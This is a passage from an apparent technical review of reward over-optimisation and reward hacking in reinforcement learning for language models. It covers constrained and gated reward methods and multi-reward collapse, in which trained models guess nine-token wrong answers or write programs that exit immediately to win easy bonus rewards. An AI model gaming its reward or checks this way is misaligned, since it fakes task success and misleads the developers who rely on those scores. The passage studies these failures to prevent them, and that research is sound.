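Each ξ_i is a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between changing the policy to increase this expression and changing each multiplier in proportion to θ_i − v_i. A component below its proxy point gains weight, and one above it loses weight. The multipliers are thus mixing weights that change during training. (PPO's KL penalty often works the same way, with a coefficient that rises when the divergence exceeds a target and falls when it doesn't.)

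Multipliers can become unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues squashed each one to between −1 and 1. They gave the KL term, which keeps the policy close to the starting policy, a weight of 2 minus the multipliers' sum. If the METEOR score is too low and the intent score too high, the weights might be 0.8 for METEOR, −0.3 for intent and 1.5 for the KL term. The negative weight trains the policy to lower its intent score.

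They compared this equality version with three others:

- The floor version requires each component to be at least at its proxy point. Its multipliers can't be negative, so it stops rewarding a component that is high enough but never pushes it back down.
- The ceiling version maximises a weighted sum of the components while keeping each at or below its proxy point.
- The penalty version has fixed weights and penalises the squared distance from each proxy point.

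### Why one KL limit cannot do the same job

Ordinary training uses fixed mixing weights and one limit on overall KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that, for a single reward, a KL penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping did. With several components, there may be no good stopping point.

The linear calculation for normally distributed features shows why. In an invented example, two components have a correlation of 0.5 under the starting policy, and their proxy points are 1 and 3 standard deviations above their starting averages.

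| Method | Weights | Rise in component 1 | Rise in component 2 | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 1.76 and 1.76 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 4.67 |
| Floors | 0 and 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Equality | −0.67 and 3.33 | 1 | 3 | 4.67 |

The first and last rows have the same KL divergence, but only the last has both components at their proxy points. With equal weights, the two components always rise by the same amount. Changing the KL limit changes both rises equally, so no limit gives rises of 1 and 3. Reaching two separate targets requires two adjustable numbers, and the KL limit is only one.

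The correlation also causes a problem for floors. Pushing component 2 to its target raises component 1 to 1.5 even when component 1 has no weight, and bringing component 1 back down to 1 requires giving it a negative weight.

In this idealised setting, a developer who already knew the right weights could fix them from the start and get the same policy, because the exact solution doesn't depend on how the weights were found. The practical advantage of the Lagrangian method is that it searches for the weights during training.

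### What the constraints achieved

The equality and floor versions both had higher evaluation scores than ordinary PPO, with the equality version slightly ahead at the end. Moskovitz and colleagues think this difference may be because the floor version pushed intent beyond its proxy point. The comparison was fair to ordinary PPO, which used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number used to find the proxy points.

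The ceiling version kept both components below their proxy points but scored lower. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the lower score to instability. In one run, the multipliers and the component scores swung widely throughout training. The theory behind the method guarantees only that their averages over training converge, not that the final policy will be good.

A further test moved both thresholds by 10%. With lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With higher ones, training gave too little weight to the KL term and over-optimised the components. A 10% change is large for a threshold of 0.48, because intent scores in the single-component runs ranged only from roughly 0.44 to 0.50. Smaller errors might do little harm, so these results don't show that the thresholds have to be very precise.

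They also trained ordinary PPO and the equality version for three times as long, with three runs of each, and the equality version was more stable. Fixed weights suit the length of training they were chosen for, but the components keep rising after that. Multipliers can respond by reducing the weight.

Finding the proxy points took ten extra runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them during a single run. Their search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, trains the policy towards each and measures the evaluation score, then replaces the worst pair, usually by reflecting it across the midpoint of the other two. The run lasted 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten trial runs and a final one, and the policy still performed strongly. However, only a small range of threshold pairs was achievable, so the search may have started near a good one. More components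 would also mean more combinations to search.

All of this evidence comes from experiments with two components, one small model and one dataset, scored with automatic metrics. Every version also needs some access to the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training occasionally to ask human evaluators, though they would prefer to avoid this.

### A fixed score can hide a changing policy

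*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* retested the equality version on a learned reward. The researchers used a single reward model as the proxy, a larger one as the gold model, and a 7-billion-parameter policy. They ran ordinary PPO several times to find the proxy reward at which the gold reward began to fall, and used the most cautious value as the threshold. The constraint kept the proxy reward near this threshold, but the gold reward continued to change.

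This can happen because many policies share the same average score, and a threshold on the average doesn't distinguish between them. In the equal-weight jumper example, always giving full instructions has an average proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 3. Giving the curt reply 80% of the time and the ramble 20% has the same average proxy reward but a true reward of 0.8.

Minimising the KL divergence should eventually select one policy among those with the right score, so the continuing change suggests that training had not settled. The researchers mention that Lagrangian methods are unstable, and a Lagrangian rule also failed later in mathematics training. They had also modified the method by clipping the multipliers instead of squashing them. The retest used only one component, so it couldn't show how well the method balances several, which is its main purpose.

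### Staying where the reward model has data

The same researchers also proposed limiting which tokens the policy may use. This is meant to keep its responses similar to those the reward model learned from, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for other responses.

The reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the responses it was trained on. A token counts as unsupported if this output gives it a probability below 0.0001. PPO's value network, which estimates future reward, then learns a very low value (−15 in these experiments) for any text ending in an unsupported token. The policy therefore learns to avoid these tokens, while the reward for supported ones stays the same.

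To check whether unsupported tokens are a useful warning sign, the researchers collected responses from three ordinary PPO runs and paired each with one from the starting policy. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the PPO response contained only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when it contained at least one unsupported token. Length could explain some of the gap, because PPO's responses grew much longer during training and a longer response is more likely to include an unsupported token.

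With proxies of three sizes, the gold reward rose throughout training and ended higher than under ordinary PPO, a KL penalty, the constrained method or combinations of several reward models. The researchers also trained policies on a reward model fitted to an existing preference dataset. With GPT-4o as the judge, the final policy beat the starting one 62% of the time, compared with 47% for ordinary PPO.

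The gold reward also kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty were already getting worse. A KL limit allows equal movement in every direction, but the reward model's data may extend far in one direction and hardly at all in another, in which case a limit tight enough for the second direction is unnecessarily strict for the first.

This method requires the reward model's training responses but no true-reward scores. It can't correct a spurious direction already present in those responses. For example, if the training data contained many apologies, an apology would consist entirely of supported tokens. The researchers acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model, and they leave rewards with several components to future work.

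### Capping and reshaping the reward

Another option is to limit the reward itself. Suppose every score lies between 0 and B. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, no response becomes more than e^(B/β) times as likely as before, and the KL divergence can't exceed B/β. If B/β is 3, no response becomes more than about 20 times as likely. A bound also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, which requires scores without an upper limit.

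Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, asked which bounded reward would lead a KL-penalised policy to the highest average learned reward. They found that the best one gives a score of B to responses whose learned reward is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The best threshold equals the average learned reward of the resulting policy, and it differs from prompt to prompt. They estimate it from ten sampled responses and replace the jump from 0 to B with a smooth S-shaped curve.

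In one of their examples, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, optimising those values directly raises the neutral answer's probability only to 23%. Optimising scores of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to two techniques that use a reward to steer a model while it writes, without retraining it. Shaping raised the average reward in all six comparisons, in one case from 3.26 to 3.40. A plain cap at B reached 3.29 in that case. With the other steering technique, the cap reduced the reward from 3.10 to 2.96, while shaping raised it to 3.37.

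These averages come from the same reward model that steered the responses, so they measure the proxy reward. GPT-4 rated the shaped responses as good as or better than the unshaped ones in 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so a method that made no difference would also score above 50%.

The theory assumes the learned reward is what the user wants, so shaping can make an error in that reward worse. With equal weights in the jumper example and B/β = 3, the best threshold is 2.73. Only the curt reply scores above it, so the assistant would give that reply 91% of the time, and the true reward would fall from 1.33 to about 1.05. A plain cap at 2 would score the full instructions and the curt reply equally. But choosing 2 requires knowing where the reward stops being reliable, which is the same information a proxy point provides.

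Capping each component of a mixture separately would not necessarily hold it at its proxy point. The intent score, for instance, is 0 or 1 for each line, and its proxy point of 0.48 is an average over many lines. A cap of 0.48 on each line would turn every 1 into 0.48 and leave every 0 unchanged. This would only cut the component's weight by about half, and every extra match would still increase the policy's reward.

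### Restricting the parameter updates

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) limit how training can change the model's parameters. They first train the model briefly on clean examples, in which it has no shortcut to exploit. For each weight matrix, they find the few directions that account for most of the change in the layer's output. During reinforcement learning, they remove the part of each update that lies outside these directions. The directions describe changes to the policy's parameters, not preference directions in a reward model.

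The idea came from comparing a normal training run with one that learned to hack. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between the main update directions at steps 20 and 80 averaged about 0.8 in the normal run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run.

They then tested the restriction on mathematics problems with a planted loophole, using a 3-billion-parameter model. The model could earn the proxy reward through the loophole, while the true reward came from an evaluation without it. The experiment did not use a learned reward.

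| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

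The second and third methods favour smoother changes in the training loss but don't restrict the direction of updates. They delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps with ordinary training, but had not reached that level after 400 steps with one trusted direction.

The restriction clearly prevented the collapse over this period, but perhaps only because it slowed learning. The true reward under the restriction was almost flat between the first and second passes, and a policy that hardly changes won't learn the loophole. Comparing the restriction with ordinary training at a much lower learning rate would help separate the effect of the trusted directions from the effect of learning slowly. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. The method also depends on having clean examples, which may be hard to identify when the flaw is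 an unknown spurious direction in a learned reward.

### Choosing how many responses to draw

For best-of-n, the simplest limit is on n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed a way to choose it called HedgeTune. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. From these it estimates the average true reward r(u) at each proxy percentile u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

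∫ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the factor n · u^(n−1) gives more weight to the highest percentiles. HedgeTune searches for the n at which the average stops rising.

The method can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 every response is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is the one at which proxy percentile and true reward are no longer correlated among the selected responses.

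Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that any bounded true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once, so it has at most one peak. However, the theorem fails for some bounded rewards. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 60th and 80th proxy percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average is 0.20 at n = 1, 0.30 at n = 3, 0.03 at n = 20 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. A search that stopped at the first peak would choose n = 3. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if r(u) changes direction at most once from the lowest percentile to the highest.

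Their first experiment met this condition by design. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward, except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When this affected only the top 5% of responses, the tuned random rule achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a second experiment, they trained small proxies on a gold model's labels, and tuning again avoided the fall in gold reward. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

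HedgeTune needs true-reward scores only once, for calibration, and a stronger reward model or a language-model judge could supply them. Because it tunes a single number for the whole reward, it can find a good stopping point for a given set of mixture weights, but it can't hold each component at its own proxy point.

### When one component is a filter

A developer can use the safety component to reject responses and then choose the highest-scoring one that remains, instead of adding safety to the other components. This applies a separate limit to safety, but how well the limit works depends on the filter's accuracy. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied what happens when a learned filter lets some unsafe responses through.

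An unsafe response is selected if it passes the filter and the reward model scores it above the other candidates that pass. Suppose 1% of all draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response can. With 100 draws, the chance of selecting an unsafe response is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%. Even a filter with a very low error rate can therefore fail almost every time with enough draws.

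The experiment used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with 256 responses to each. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark was used to label which were unsafe. The table gives the share of selected responses that were unsafe.

| Reward model | n = 1 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

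The responses and the filter were identical in both rows, so the reward models' rankings account for the whole difference. At n = 256, in 1.6% of cases, no safe response was available under either model. An unsafe response ranked above at least one safe response in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

Wachi and colleagues also limited how far the selected responses could differ, as measured by χ², from a random choice among those that passed the filter. In theory, this caps the effect of the reward model's ranking however large n becomes. It can't remove the filter's errors, because even a random choice among the accepted responses is sometimes unsafe. With Beaver, the limit kept the unsafe share closer to that of random choice. With Skywork, the unsafe share was higher with the limit (8.7%) than with ordinary selection (6.8%), because Skywork's ranking favoured safe responses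 and the limit reduced its effect. To know in advance whether the limit will help, a developer would need safety labels for the highest-scoring responses that pass the filter.

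## Why does the easiest component tend to take over?

A weighted sum lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. If one component is much easier to earn than the rest, a policy can raise its total by earning that one every time and neglecting the others. This can happen even when every component measures something people want.

### When the easy behaviour earns more

Li and colleagues show how in a small model with two components, each worth 0 or 1. The primary component is what the developer mainly cares about, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. The auxiliary component is a bonus, such as one for brevity. The policy chooses among three actions:

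- The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward. With probability η it earns the primary reward too.
- The intended action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it misses the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability ρ.
- The third action earns nothing.

Li and colleagues call η the compatibility of the two components and ρ the primary success rate. In an example where η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the easy action might be guessing and the intended one working the problem out. A guess is always short and is right 10% of the time. A worked solution is right 91% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) and short 10% of the time.

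| Action | Correct | Short | Plain sum | True reward, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Work it out | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The plain sum is higher for guessing, although the true reward is more than four times higher for working the problem out. The sum gives a short wrong answer as much reward as a long correct one, so it favours whichever action earns its point more reliably. That action is guessing, because working the problem out sometimes fails to earn its point. The gap between the sums is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), or 0.09 here, and it disappears only if η or ρ is exactly 1.

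Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then ends up always choosing the easy action, whatever the policy's starting probabilities. The theorem covers every rule that credits the two components equally, provided that earning one is worth more than earning neither and no more than earning both. It assumes a single prompt and replaces each random update with its average.

The takeover can look like progress at first. Li and colleagues simulated a policy that started with a 45% chance of working the problem out, a 5% chance of guessing and a 50% chance of doing neither. GRPO first made worked solutions more common, because they earned more reward than doing neither, and the true reward rose. Guessing then gradually displaced them. After about 10,000 updates, the policy guessed 99% of the time and the true reward had fallen towards 0.19.

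The theorem describes where training ends, and training can take a very long time to get there. In one case with a compatibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.5, the takeover needed a million updates. The takeover is also not always a failure. If the true reward is itself a weighted sum, the intended action is better only when ρ times the primary weight exceeds the auxiliary weight. Someone who values brevity almost as much as correctness would therefore be right to prefer the guess.

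### Brevity against correctness

Li and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and another 1 for a response under 200 tokens. In a second test, they replaced the brevity reward with a deliberately flawed reward for any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

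| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Mean length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| The lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Each reward standardised, then added | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
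| Brevity or negativity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every rule except the last produced a model that gave an answer without showing any working. Its guesses were right often enough to beat the untrained model, but the untrained model's score is probably low because its responses averaged 497 tokens and many would have been cut off at the 512-token limit before reaching an answer. The fair comparison is with the model trained on correctness alone, which solved nearly three times as many problems as the model trained on the sum.

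Taking the lower of the two rewards can still favour guessing. A short wrong answer earns nothing, but so does a correct solution of 300 tokens, while a lucky guess earns full marks.

The Lagrangian rule loosely adapts the original form of constrained training. It required at least half of responses to be short and lowered the weight on brevity whenever more than half were. Once nearly all responses were short, that weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The policy's responses were still only nine tokens long at the end of training. By the time the weight reached zero, the policy rarely wrote out a solution, so there were few correct long responses to reinforce. Removing the brevity bonus after brevity has taken over may therefore be too late.

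The same problem appeared in programming. Training Qwen3-4B on an equal sum of a correctness reward and a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds lowered its pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350, while training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593. When Li and colleagues set the limit at 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, the model learned to write programs that exited immediately, and its pass@4 fell to 0.108.

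A KL penalty did not help with the mathematics. A weak one (β = 0.01) allowed the same collapse, and a strong one (β = 1) kept the model close to its untrained accuracy.

### Counting the bonus only when the answer is right

The last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own method, trust-anchored gating. It picks one component as the "anchor" and multiplies the others by it. For two components, the reward is

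anchor × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the reward is 1 for a short correct answer, 0.5 for a long correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer. In the three-action model, this gating reverses the theorem's result, so GRPO ends up always choosing the intended action, for any positive λ and any starting point, as long as that action sometimes succeeds. On Qwen3-4B, gating shortened responses by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but lowered pass@4 by about 5 points.

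A gate removes the credit for short wrong answers but does not penalise them. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 39% of responses after gated training were both short and wrong. After training on correctness alone, only 11% were short, whether right or wrong. When a problem is too hard for the model, it loses no reward under the gate by giving up early, and a habit of answering briefly learned on easier problems can spread to hard ones.

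The developer normally knows which component matters most, but Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the anchor automatically. They train the model briefly on each component alone and pick the one that moves the policy least, as measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the policy towards responses it would almost never have written before. Correctness moved the policy least in every test, and the auxiliary rewards moved it between 2.8 and 23 times as far. However, the method would also choose a reward that gave every response the same score, because that reward would not move the policy at all. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

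### Where the sum did not collapse

The easiest component often took over in these experiments, but not always. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the reward for negative answers had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, as the table shows, but Qwen3-1.7B collapsed under the same weights.

Some Llama models also remained fairly accurate under the brevity reward, which for them required fewer than 128 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the equal sum learned to reason within the limit. That combination of model and rule and three others had accuracies between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.77 for training on correctness alone. These models solved about half of their problems at the start of training, so they could earn the correctness reward much more easily than the Qwen models could.

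The largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, collapsed to nine-token answers early in training under the equal sum, then recovered and oscillated. It finished with an accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.708 when trained on correctness alone. With the reward for negative answers, it matched correctness-only training for most of the run, a stretch of hundreds of steps, before its accuracy collapsed to 0.044.

### Is it just a badly chosen exchange rate?

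A sceptic could object that the fault lies in the chosen weights, not in adding rewards together. A developer who gives brevity and correctness equal weight has made a short wrong answer worth as much as a long right one, and training optimises the model accordingly. The fix would be to lower the weight on brevity.

The objection holds for the equal sum. Li and colleagues report how often Qwen3-4B's responses were correct and how often they were short, which is enough to calculate each trained policy's reward under either set of weights.

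| Qwen3-4B trained on | Correct | Short | Equal sum | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Equal sum | 0.207 | 1.000 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.20 | 0.28 |

When the two components are weighted equally, guessing earns far more reward than solving problems. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, solving problems earns more, but the policy trained with those weights still learned to guess. Its final average reward was 0.28, whereas a policy trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.47. The exchange rate between the two components cannot explain this result, because training failed to maximise the combined reward.

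Li and colleagues attribute this to GRPO standardising rewards within each group, which can cancel the effect of a small weight. Each group below contains eight responses to one prompt. In the first, two responses are correct and long, two are wrong and short, and four are wrong and long. In the second, all eight are wrong: two are short and six are long.

| Group | Weights | Advantage if correct and long | If wrong and short | If wrong and long |
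|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Two correct | 0.9 and 0.1 | +1.72 | −0.40 | −0.66 |
| None correct | 0.5 and 0.5 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| None correct | 0.9 and 0.1 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Lowering the weight on brevity makes short wrong answers less likely when some responses in the group are correct. When none are correct, the rewards differ only because of length, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight, whether it is 0.5 or 0.001. A short wrong answer to a problem that no response solved is then reinforced as strongly as a correct answer to a problem that two in eight responses solved.

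In any mixture, if all the responses in a group score the same on the heavily weighted components, a lightly weighted component determines their ranking.

In Li and colleagues' simulations, the largest safe weight on the auxiliary reward therefore shrinks as problems get harder. With a compatibility of zero and a success rate of 0.7, the intended action wins if the auxiliary weight is below 0.88 of the primary weight. With a success rate of 0.3, the limit falls to 0.21 if the policy starts out favouring the intended action. If it starts out favouring the easy action, even one thousandth of the primary weight is too much. A real training set mixes easy and hard problems, and the same weights have to work for all of them.

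The results on negative answers fit this explanation. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. At every weight, nearly all answers ended up negative and accuracy ended at 0.02 to 0.03. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse. Qwen3-4B, which did not collapse at a weight of 0.1, solves more of these problems, so more of its groups would contain at least one correct response.

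A more direct test would be to run Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, with unequal weights. This would show how much of the damage comes from standardisation. Li and colleagues' theory predicts that, at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training with Dr. GRPO would lead to the intended action whenever the success rate is above 0.11. They report results only for equal weights, where it collapsed, as the theory also predicts.

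### Standardising each component separately

Adding the component rewards before standardising also loses information. Suppose a group has two responses and one beats the other on a single component. Their advantages are +1 and −1. If the better response wins on both components, the gap between the totals is twice as large, but the standardised advantages are still +1 and −1.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising each component separately within the group before adding the results. In the example, a win on one component then gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, and a win on both gives them +2 and −2. A second normalisation, across the whole batch, keeps the overall scale from growing as developers add components. On a tool-calling task, the method improved convergence on both the format and correctness rewards.

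Standardising each component separately can make tiny differences count for a lot, and it doesn't determine which component matters more. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight correct responses, one of which has a length score 0.01 lower than the others. Correctness contributes nothing because it is constant, while standardisation turns the 0.01 difference into a combined score of −2.47 for the slightly longer response. In another group, four responses are correct with full marks for length, and four are wrong and get no credit for length. Each wrong response scores −1.87, so a correct response that is very slightly too long can be penalised more than a wrong one in a different group.

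The length reward in this example already had a gate, which kept a failing response's length score from exceeding its correctness score. Gating solves the problem in groups with no correct response, but when every response in a group is correct, the bonus alone again determines the ranking. This also happens with ordinary GRPO, so it may explain some of the accuracy that trust-anchored gating lost.

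Leng and colleagues used GDPO to train models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing together. Every task had a gated length reward, and writing also had a gated score from a learned reward model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, removing all the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. Halving their weights instead raised the mathematics score by much less.

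The proposed remedy, CONCUR, adjusts the bonuses within each group. It changes the standardised scores as little as possible while ensuring that a response with a higher primary score never gets a lower bonus, and that all responses with a perfect primary score get the same bonus. Across 15 benchmarks, this raised the average score from 54.3 to 58.7 on Qwen3-4B-Base, from 58.4 to 64.0 on Qwen3-8B-Base and from 53.9 to 59.1 on OLMo-3-7B. However, the bonus no longer distinguishes between perfect answers, so on a task where answers are either right or wrong, CONCUR can't favour a shorter correct solution over a longer one, even if the developer prefers it.

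Leng and colleagues also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. On mathematics, this version scored more than six points lower than training without the gated rewards. Skipping the division therefore doesn't remove the problem when the bonuses have equal weight and still rank the correct responses.

### Weights that change during training

If no fixed weight is safe, the weights could change in response to what the policy has already learned. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first documents a takeover during training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, correct formatting and staying within a length budget. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model now gave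 mostly short, well-formatted wrong answers, and the formatting and length rewards together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection, recalculates the weights during training from running averages of each component's score. For each component it multiplies three numbers:

- The shortfall is larger when the component's average μ is below the average m over all components. The formula is softplus(5(m − μ)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z).
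- The volatility is 1 + σ/μ, where σ is the component's standard deviation.
- The progress term is softplus(−5Δ), where Δ is the latest change in the component's average. It is larger when the component has stalled or is getting worse.

The products are rescaled so that the weights average 1. Suppose that accuracy averages 0.2, formatting and length each average 0.9, every reward is either 0 or 1, and nothing is changing. The shortfall is 2.43 for accuracy and 0.27 for each of the others, and the volatility is 3 for accuracy and 1.33 for each of the others. The weights are therefore 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 each for formatting and length. A well-formatted, short, wrong answer earns 0.27, compared with 2 under equal weights, and a correct answer that fails on formatting and length earns 2.73, compared with 1.

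The table shows average results on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Formatting | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Equal weights made the model worse at mathematics than it was before training. Adaptive weights raised accuracy by 23 points over equal weights but lowered the average of all three scores by almost 9. Anyone who valued the three equally should prefer equal weights, so Yuan and colleagues' case for their method depends on accuracy mattering most. The method gives more weight to whichever component is lagging, regardless of its importance, and here that was accuracy. If the hardest component to satisfy had been a minor one, such as an awkward formatting rule, the same formulas would have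 given it the largest weight.

The comparison also leaves the exchange-rate objection partly open. Accuracy ends up with 20 times the weight of formatting in the calculation above, but Yuan and colleagues did not test a fixed ratio near 20. Their most lopsided fixed weights gave accuracy twice the weight of each other component, which raised accuracy to 45.9.

Equal weights did less harm under GDPO and PPO, which don't standardise the summed reward within each group. Accuracy was 52.5 with GDPO and 54.3 with PPO. This is consistent with GRPO's standardisation contributing to the collapse. But PPO raised the formatting score only to 53.5, so it may have done less harm because it optimised the sum less. The base model also mattered. Under GRPO with equal weights, DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 8.5 to 15.9, and adaptive weights added only another 2.7 points.

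### Reports from practice

The same problem has turned up in projects not designed to produce it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter search agent, a model that looks things up before answering. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts. One measured the overlap between the answer and the reference answer, and another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text. The other three penalised too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

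By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Training broke down at step 1,302, with responses running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training broke down again at step 1,416. How far exact matches fell is uncertain, because many of the project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset.

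Verma's remedy was a smooth gate. If F is the overlap with the reference answer, between 0 and 1, the other four parts are multiplied by F × σ(F), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so partly correct answers get partial credit for good behaviour. The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is completely wrong, so failing after thirty searches is penalised no more than failing after one. Verma warns that a gate cannot help when almost every answer is wrong, because the other rewards almost never count.

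In a later test, removing the gate made the agent worse but did not make training collapse, perhaps because the later runs included other stabilising changes. Training did collapse when the reward was answer overlap alone, and the agent made large numbers of pointless searches. The extra components were therefore useful here, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiments it was safe to reward correctness alone.

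Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, warns of "greedy reward hacking" of weighted sums, in which the system finds one sub-score it can increase and ignores the rest. The guide recommends lowering that sub-score's weight and says that getting the weights right may take two or three trial runs. This advice may work better for AlphaEvolve than for GRPO, because AlphaEvolve searches for programs instead of training a policy on standardised rewards.

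### Milder effects with learned rewards

The most severe collapses all involved rule-based or synthetic components, such as a token limit, a formatting check or a planted reward for negative answers. A nine-token guess always gets the maximum score for brevity. Learned rewards usually give graded scores, and several of them often rise together, so there may be no easy response that scores well on one and badly on the rest.

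Yuan and colleagues tested this case by training on ArmoRM's helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score rose from 57.9 to 78.9, and all three components improved. Adaptive weights raised the average to 79.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.0 with equal weights and 81.6 with adaptive weights. Rebalancing therefore added about 0.6 points, compared with 23 points of accuracy in mathematics. They attribute the small effect to the high correlation between the heads.

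However, ArmoRM also supplied the test scores, so these are proxy rewards. No head fell behind the others, but that doesn't establish whether the responses got better. If the three heads shared a spurious direction, their scores would all rise together as the policy exploited it, and no adjustment of the weights would reveal the problem.

Leng and colleagues' writing task is a partial check, because its main score came from a judge model and one of its bonuses from a separate learned reward model. During training with GDPO, the bonus came to conflict with the judge. By the end, more than half of the variation in the bonus's standardised scores, measured by their squares, ran against the judge's ranking. The score on writing benchmarks still rose from 33.9 to 62.3 with GDPO, and to 68.6 with CONCUR. The judge used in training also scored these benchmarks, and CONCUR's advantage was smaller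 under a judge from another model family.

An earlier experiment had shown learned components competing without a collapse. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark specific errors in long answers to factual questions. They trained three reward models on these annotations, for relevance (weighted 0.3), factual accuracy (0.5) and completeness (0.3), and used PPO with a KL penalty to optimise the weighted sum.

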